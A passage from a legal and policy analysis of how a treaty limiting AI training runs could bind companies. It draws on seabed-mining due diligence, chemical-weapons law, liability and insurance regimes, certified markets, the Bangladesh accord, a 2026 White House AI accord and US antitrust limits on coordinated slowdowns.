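Paragraph 3 could let one Canadian province hold up ratification. Negotiators could reduce that risk by including only a few duties that need provincial laws, such as access to public universities' computing centres. Under paragraph 2, the US federal government would have to act on Ohio's subsidy when the state granted it, probably months before the company could start the run.

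## Binding companies

A ban on subsidies does not stop a rich company from paying for a forbidden training run itself. Treaties normally impose no duties directly on companies, so a drafter must either bind them through national law or get them to sign an agreement themselves, and other industries have tried both.

### What a state owes when a company breaks the rule

The clearest account of a state's duty comes from deep-sea mining. Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, a company may mine the seabed beyond national waters only if a state sponsors it. According to the American Society of International Law (ASIL), Nauru and Tonga each sponsored a commercial mining company, then asked the International Seabed Authority to defer the applications. Nauru, a Pacific island with about 12,000 people, feared that an accident could cost more than it could pay. In 2010 it proposed asking how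 far a sponsoring state is liable. The Seabed Disputes Chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS) answered in *Responsibilities and Obligations of States with Respect to Activities in the Area* (2011).

The convention requires sponsoring states "to ensure" that their companies comply. The Chamber read this as a duty of *due diligence*, which means that the state must do its utmost to make the company comply but does not guarantee compliance. The state must pass suitable laws, monitor the company and enforce the rules. If the company breaks them anyway, the state is liable only for its own failures. The standard is stricter for riskier activities, and precautions that are sufficient now may become insufficient as scientific knowledge advances.

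Suppose a company in Oregon completes a training run of 10²⁵ operations, ten times the limit in the MIRI draft. The forbidden model then exists whether or not the United States has met its duty. The United States has probably met it if it licenses large clusters, meters them and sends inspectors, and the company deceived them all with false power records. It has not met it if it has a law but only three officials, who never inspect sites outside Washington.

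Two features of the seabed rules would work badly for AI. A sponsor is liable only if its failure led to damage, which the Chamber called an exception to customary law. A secret training run may harm nobody for months, so an AI treaty should say that a breach doesn't require damage. The rules also rely on due diligence, which the Chamber conceded is hard to describe precisely. A treaty can reduce that problem by listing the minimum measures each state must take and requiring the state to prove that it took them.

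The Chamber declined to set a lower general standard for developing countries. It reasoned that companies from rich countries would otherwise set up subsidiaries in poor ones to escape stricter rules, creating sponsoring states "of convenience". AI companies could likewise put data centres in countries with looser rules.

Drafters can also make states guarantee their companies' conduct. Under the 1972 convention on space objects, a launching state must pay for damage on the ground even if it took every precaution, and this rule covers private launches from its territory. After a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor broke up over northern Canada in 1978, Canada claimed about C$6 million and the Soviet Union paid C$3 million. Governments that face such bills have a good reason to supervise launch companies and make them buy insurance. They would be much slower to give such a guarantee for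 AI companies, because the possible losses are far larger and nobody can estimate them.

### Licences and criminal penalties

Article VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention is the usual model for the first route, national law. Each party must forbid people and companies on its territory to do anything the convention forbids to states, and must make violations a crime. It must also apply its criminal law to its nationals abroad, but this duty covers only "natural persons", meaning human beings. The convention therefore requires Britain to prosecute a British chemist who makes nerve gas in another country, but not a British company that does the same. An AI treaty should cover companies abroad as well, because the company owns the chips and the model, and its engineers may come from a dozen countries.

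A licensing system lets an official stop a company before a court has ruled, but every government has to pass and enforce the law. In 2020, 23 years after the Chemical Weapons Convention entered into force, more than a third of its parties still lacked laws covering all the main measures. These gaps did limited harm because most of the countries had little chemical industry. Similar gaps in an AI agreement could do more harm, because a country with no AI industry could still host a foreign-owned data centre.

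National licensing also leaves enforcement to a government that may want the company to succeed. A ministry that regards its leading AI developer as a strategic asset will be reluctant to shut down that developer's largest cluster. Due diligence helps here only if outsiders can see how the ministry uses its powers.

### Liability and insurance

The second route makes the operator pay for harm, whether or not it was careless. After the tanker *Torrey Canyon* ran aground off Cornwall in 1967, states agreed on a convention that makes shipowners liable for oil pollution. Ships carrying more than 2,000 tonnes of oil as cargo must have insurance, and victims can claim directly from the insurer. Parties must require this insurance of any such ship that enters their ports, even if it is registered in a non-party state. An AI treaty could copy that rule by requiring proof of insurance from any developer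 that sells to customers in a member state, wherever the developer is based.

The nuclear liability conventions of 1960 and 1963 direct all claims to the operator of the plant, even if a supplier's faulty part caused the accident, so victims know whom to sue. Without a similar rule, the victim of a rogue AI agent might have to work out whether the developer, the cloud company or the customer was responsible, and each might blame the others.

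Insurers have a financial reason to inspect what they cover, and their inspections could supplement public ones. But insurance has limits, and the damage from a few accidents has far exceeded them. When the tanker *Prestige* sank off Spain in 2002, the owner's liability limit under the oil convention was about €23 million. Spanish courts later put the damage above €1.5 billion. Tokyo Electric had insured the Fukushima nuclear plant for 120 billion yen, but compensation for the 2011 accident has exceeded 10 trillion yen, and the company needed state support to pay it.

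A company that considers only its own costs weighs

*p* × min(*L*, *C*),

where *p* is the chance of an accident, *L* the loss it would cause and *C* the most that the company and its insurer could pay. Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of damage, and *C* is $20 billion. The expected harm to the world is $1 billion, but the company's expected bill is only $20 million, so it has no financial reason to spend more than that on prevention. Liability suits incidents like the Hugging Face break-in, where a court can estimate the loss and the developer can pay it. It does little about the catastrophes that MIRI fears, because nobody would be left to collect.

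### Market access for certified countries

Under the third route, a company can sell its products abroad only if its home country supervises it properly. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager et al., 2023) proposes a certifying organisation to apply this rule, much as international bodies already audit national regulators of aviation and shipping. The trade restrictions would also cover goods made using AI, so a government that neglected one reckless developer would hurt its other exporters, who would press it to act.

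Governments have not created such an organisation. In November 2024 several of them launched a network of AI safety institutes, which compares testing methods but does not certify anyone. The European Union's AI Act regulates the developer instead, so an American company that sells a model in the EU must follow EU rules regardless of American law.

Certifying countries has worked in aviation. In May 2021 the US regulator downgraded Mexico's aviation authority, and Mexican airlines could no longer add routes to the United States. Mexico amended its aviation law and regained the higher rating in September 2023, but until then the downgrade hurt all its airlines, including the careful ones.

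A trade dispute over shrimp shows how to avoid that unfairness. The United States banned shrimp from countries it had not certified as protecting sea turtles. In 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body ruled against how the United States applied the ban, partly because the country turned away shrimp that boats from uncertified countries had caught with turtle-safe nets. The United States then accepted such shipments and recognised foreign programmes as effective as its own, and in 2001 the Appellate Body upheld the revised ban. An AI scheme could similarly let a developer in an uncertified country qualify by admitting inspectors.

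Import bans are harder to enforce on AI models than on goods like shrimp, because users can download a model without it passing through customs. Market access also gives little leverage over a country whose products are in high demand. Few governments would give up American models because the United States had failed its audit.

### The Bangladesh accord

Companies can also bind themselves by contract. In April 2013 the Rana Plaza building near Dhaka collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people, most of them garment workers. Within weeks, clothing brands began signing the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh with the global union federations IndustriALL and UNI. More than 200 brands eventually joined. They promised to have their suppliers' factories inspected, to make sure money was available for repairs, and to stop buying from factories that refused to make them.

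The unions could take a brand to binding arbitration, and did so twice in 2016. They accused the brands of failing to make suppliers repair factories on time and of not helping to pay for the repairs. The Permanent Court of Arbitration in The Hague administered both cases without naming the brands. One brand settled in December 2017. The other agreed in January 2018 to pay $2.3 million, of which $2 million went towards repairs at more than 150 factories and the rest to a union fund for workers. Inspectors visited more than 1,600 factories under the accord, and by 2020 factory owners had fixed roughly 90% of the hazards found in the first inspections.

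This success depended on the unions, which had a reason to complain, members inside the factories and a contract that gave them a right to sue. An AI contract would need a similar counterparty. The treaty's inspectorate is the obvious candidate, and an association of AI company employees could be another. Arbitration would also work across borders, since a 1958 convention generally requires courts in more than 170 countries, including the United States and China, to enforce foreign arbitral awards. But courts are used to collecting money under these awards and have much less experience of enforcing an arbitrator's order to stop a training run.

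Both Bangladesh cases took more than a year. Faster arbitration for AI would need an arbitrator on call who could pause a training run within hours and hear the full arguments later.

### The White House Accord

The signatories of the White House Accord of 29 September 2026 have no such counterparty. WBOI's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reports that President Trump signed it with Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk for xAI. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the meeting but did not sign. Both companies run very large data centres that AI developers rent.

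The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of the one-page text, which contains four commitments. On 3 December officials met the companies and set dates for some of the commitments. The White House statement on that meeting, which CNA (2026) quotes from a Reuters report, is firmer on some points than others.

| Commitment in the Accord | Date set on 3 December | What is still open |
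|---|---|---|
| Internal controls that monitor models during training and deployment and keep them from hacking | A process for introducing them by 31 December 2026; minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 | Who judges whether the standards are adequate |
| An internal team that checks the controls and has problems fixed | 31 December 2026 | Whether the team can stop a run |
| An independent external auditor or evaluator | 31 December 2026 | Who counts as independent, and who sees the reports |
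| An independent board committee that receives those reports | The companies "will aim" to have it meet by 31 January 2027 | What happens if it doesn't meet |

Only a plan for the technical controls is due in December. Sputnik's *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), from a Russian state outlet, quotes more of the White House statement, which refers to "a roadmap and timeline". The companies are to hire auditors a month before the minimum standards are due, so the auditors may have no agreed measure to start from. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the Accord provides no common auditor and no single method of testing. Six auditors could therefore apply six different standards, and outsiders could not compare the results.

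Trump called the Accord "morally binding". Its text says it "may make sense" to turn the steps into law over time. According to WBOI, companies had already taken some of these steps before signing. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center said the risks would fall only with legal liability, regulation and a fundamental change in the race among developers. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, thought the Accord balanced regulation with room to innovate.

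Even a voluntary promise can have some legal effect. US law forbids companies to deceive consumers, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has used it against companies that broke published promises. Facebook settled such a case over privacy in 2012 and paid $5 billion in 2019 for violating the settlement. A company that announced an external auditor and never hired one could face a similar case, but only if the FTC chose to bring it, and a foreign government could do nothing to enforce the promise.

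The United States also could not cite the Accord as proof that it had carried out a treaty. In its summary of the 2011 opinion, ITLOS states that a sponsoring state's measures must consist of laws, regulations and administrative measures. The Accord is a page of promises and does not meet that standard, although the auditors' reports could help an agency that had its own legal powers.

### What became of earlier pledges

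Companies have made similar pledges before. From July 2023, the Biden administration collected voluntary commitments on testing and security from 16 companies. These commitments depended partly on that administration, which was about to leave office after Trump won the 2024 election. FedScoop then asked all 16 companies whether they would keep their commitments, and only some said they would (*Where Biden's voluntary AI commitments go from here*).

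The Seoul commitments of May 2024 were more specific. Sixteen companies signed at first, including one Chinese developer, Zhipu, and four more joined later. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit of February 2025. The framework had to set thresholds above which severe risks would be intolerable, and the company promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below them.

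METR counted 12 published frameworks by March 2025, all from Seoul signatories, though xAI's was a draft. So 60 per cent of the 20 companies had kept the easiest promise at about the agreed time. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its commitments by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro before publishing detailed safety information. Google replied that it was honouring them, and no one had the authority to settle the dispute.

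It is much harder to tell whether companies have kept the promise to stop, because each sets its own threshold and can change it. In April 2025 OpenAI stated in its revised framework that it might relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. This is understandable in a competitive market, but it lets the least careful company lower the standard for the others. A limit set by law, or a contract that no signatory can amend alone, would prevent this.

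### Companies that move, rent or release

Deep-sea mining also shows how a company can leave a regime. In April 2025, the Canadian company that owns Nauru's mining venture applied through an American subsidiary for US permits to mine the international seabed. The United States has never joined the Law of the Sea Convention, so the company no longer needed to wait for the seabed authority to finish its mining rules. An AI developer could do the same by training its next model in a country outside the treaty.

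Article 139 of the convention covers companies that have a party's nationality and those that a party or its nationals "effectively" control. If an AI treaty used the same two tests, a home state would have to prevent its companies from exceeding the limit anywhere. It could enforce this as long as they kept staff, bank accounts or customers at home. If a company moved its founders, engineers and money to a non-party, its old regulator could no longer reach it, and the remaining tool would be to deny chips to its new host country.

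*Renting* is easier than moving. At half its peak speed, one H100 would need about 560,000 hours to perform 10²⁴ operations. At $2 an hour, roughly the market price in 2025, a forbidden run would cost

560,000 × $2 ≈ $1.1 million.

Customers can rent computing without owning a data centre, so licensing data centre owners is not enough. The companies that rent out computing must also know who their customers are and how much computing each one uses in total.

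American export controls have begun to work this way. Kasanmascheff (2026), in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*, describes a Commerce Department rule in effect since 19 November. It requires a licence for certain chip shipments to data centres abroad that supply significant computing power to companies headquartered in China or some other countries. An operator can also need a licence to start serving such a customer with chips it already has. The rule depends on finding out who is behind the customer. Lau and colleagues report that Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore and a major Nvidia customer, is accused of helping to provide restricted chips to China.

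*Subsidiaries* may face conflicting orders from their own government and their parent company's. In 1982 the United States extended its embargo on equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline to foreign subsidiaries of American companies. A court in The Hague ordered Sensor Nederland, the Dutch subsidiary of a Texan company, to deliver the equipment it had withheld, because American law could not govern a Dutch company's contract. President Reagan lifted the measures that November. Treaty parties can avoid such conflicts by agreeing in advance that both the parent's state and the subsidiary's may enforce the limit.

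A subsidiary can also protect its parent from claims. In 1998 the US Supreme Court held that a parent company is not liable for a subsidiary's pollution merely because it owns the subsidiary. An AI developer could put a risky project into a subsidiary with few assets, so liability and fines should apply to the whole corporate group.

*Open model weights* from a country outside the treaty are the hardest case. In January 2025 Italy's privacy regulator blocked the DeepSeek app, but Italians could still download the weights and run the model on their own machines. A treaty party can forbid cloud companies to host such a model or train it further, which would stop most large-scale use, but it cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded.

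| Case | National licensing | Operator liability | Certified markets | Company contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training moves to a non-party | Works while people or assets stay behind | Limited to assets and insurance within reach | Works if the company wants to sell to members | Works if the contract applies worldwide |
| Computing rented in a third country | Works if the law covers customers and landlords | Needs a rule on who counts as the operator | Weak, since buyers cannot see where training took place | Works if the customer or landlord has signed |
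| Subsidiary | Works if the law looks at control | Fails if the subsidiary has no money and the parent is protected | Depends on where the subsidiary is | Works if the parent signs for the group |
| Open weights from a non-party | Covers hosts and users only | Usually leaves nobody to sue | Stops paid services but not downloads | No effect on a developer that has not signed |

National licensing handles most of these cases if the drafters write it broadly enough. The other routes can support it:

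> (1) Each Party shall apply the limits to everyone in its territory and, wherever they act, to its nationals, companies incorporated or headquartered in its territory, and companies that any of these control. Fines shall reflect the whole group's turnover. (2) Each Party shall at least license and meter every cluster above [size], inspect it every year without warning, and give one authority the power to switch it off. (3) If a company exceeds a limit, the Party is in breach, even if no damage has occurred, unless it shows the experts within 14 days that it took and enforced these measures. (4) Operators shall establish who controls each customer that rents more than [amount] of computing, and report the customer's use to the authority, which shall add up the use of companies under common control. (5) No operator shall host or further train a model that any developer, anywhere, trained above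 the limit after this Agreement took effect. (6) To receive a licence, a company shall sign a contract with the Inspectorate that covers its whole group, admits inspectors and accepts binding arbitration.

Paragraph 6 follows the practice of the seabed authority, which signs a contract with each mining company as well as requiring a sponsor. Paragraph 4 will be unpopular with cloud customers who want privacy, so the reporting threshold should be high enough to exclude ordinary businesses. At a threshold of 10²² operations, a customer would have to spend about $11,000 on H100 time before anyone reported them.

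### When rivals agree to slow down

A contract between an inspectorate and one company raises few competition-law problems, but an agreement among companies is riskier. Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and injured customers can sue for three times their loss. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that courts could treat a joint slowdown as an agreement to restrict output or innovation. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) identifies a possible problem even in the Accord's promise that its signatories will meet regularly to set standards.

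Customers have already sued AI companies over an alleged agreement to slow down. On 12 September, Amodei published an essay calling for the industry to slow down, and the heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed with him the same day. Six days later, four subscribers to the companies' chatbots filed a case in California, according to Huamani's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Los Angeles Times, 2026). They argue that a joint slowdown makes their subscriptions less valuable, but they do not object if each company decides on its own to slow down. They will have to prove that the executives made an agreement and did not merely voice similar opinions.

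Amodei had foreseen the difficulty and asked the government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Sam Altman of OpenAI replied that companies could start work without one. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that by 7 October AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a much wider exemption, which would let them coordinate a slowdown.

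Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC, suspects that large companies want both regulation and an antitrust exemption to keep competitors out. The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* reports a similar complaint from Aidan Gomez of Cohere, a smaller Canadian developer. Officials are less worried about companies sharing safety information. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, offered to meet any laboratory with a concern and pointed to a 2014 statement that lets companies exchange technical information about cyber threats. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* cautions that this statement does not necessarily cover agreements on the pace of development or the timing of releases.

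A bill by Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff stays on the safer side of that line because it would help companies warn each other but would not let them agree to stop training. It would protect the exchange of information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to steal data, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*. Its sponsors sought to pass it as part of the annual defence bill, which Congress had not finished by late November.

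The companies cannot rely on safety as a defence either. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding. The society had argued that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings, but the Court held that only Congress could decide that competition itself was harmful. A promise among AI developers not to exceed 10²⁴ operations would face the same objection.

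Section 708 of the Defense Production Act gives companies a narrow defence against antitrust claims when they follow a voluntary agreement sponsored by the government. The attorney general must first find that no method less harmful to competition would achieve the agreement's purpose. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used the section in 2020 to let companies coordinate medical supplies. The law exists to help the country produce what its defence requires, so using it to restrict production would require a bold interpretation.

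A statute implementing a treaty would solve most of the antitrust problem, because each company would be obeying Congress rather than an agreement with its rivals. Companies may also lobby Congress together for such a statute, because the Supreme Court has held since 1961 that the Sherman Act does not forbid lobbying. They would still need to avoid discussing prices and product plans with each other.
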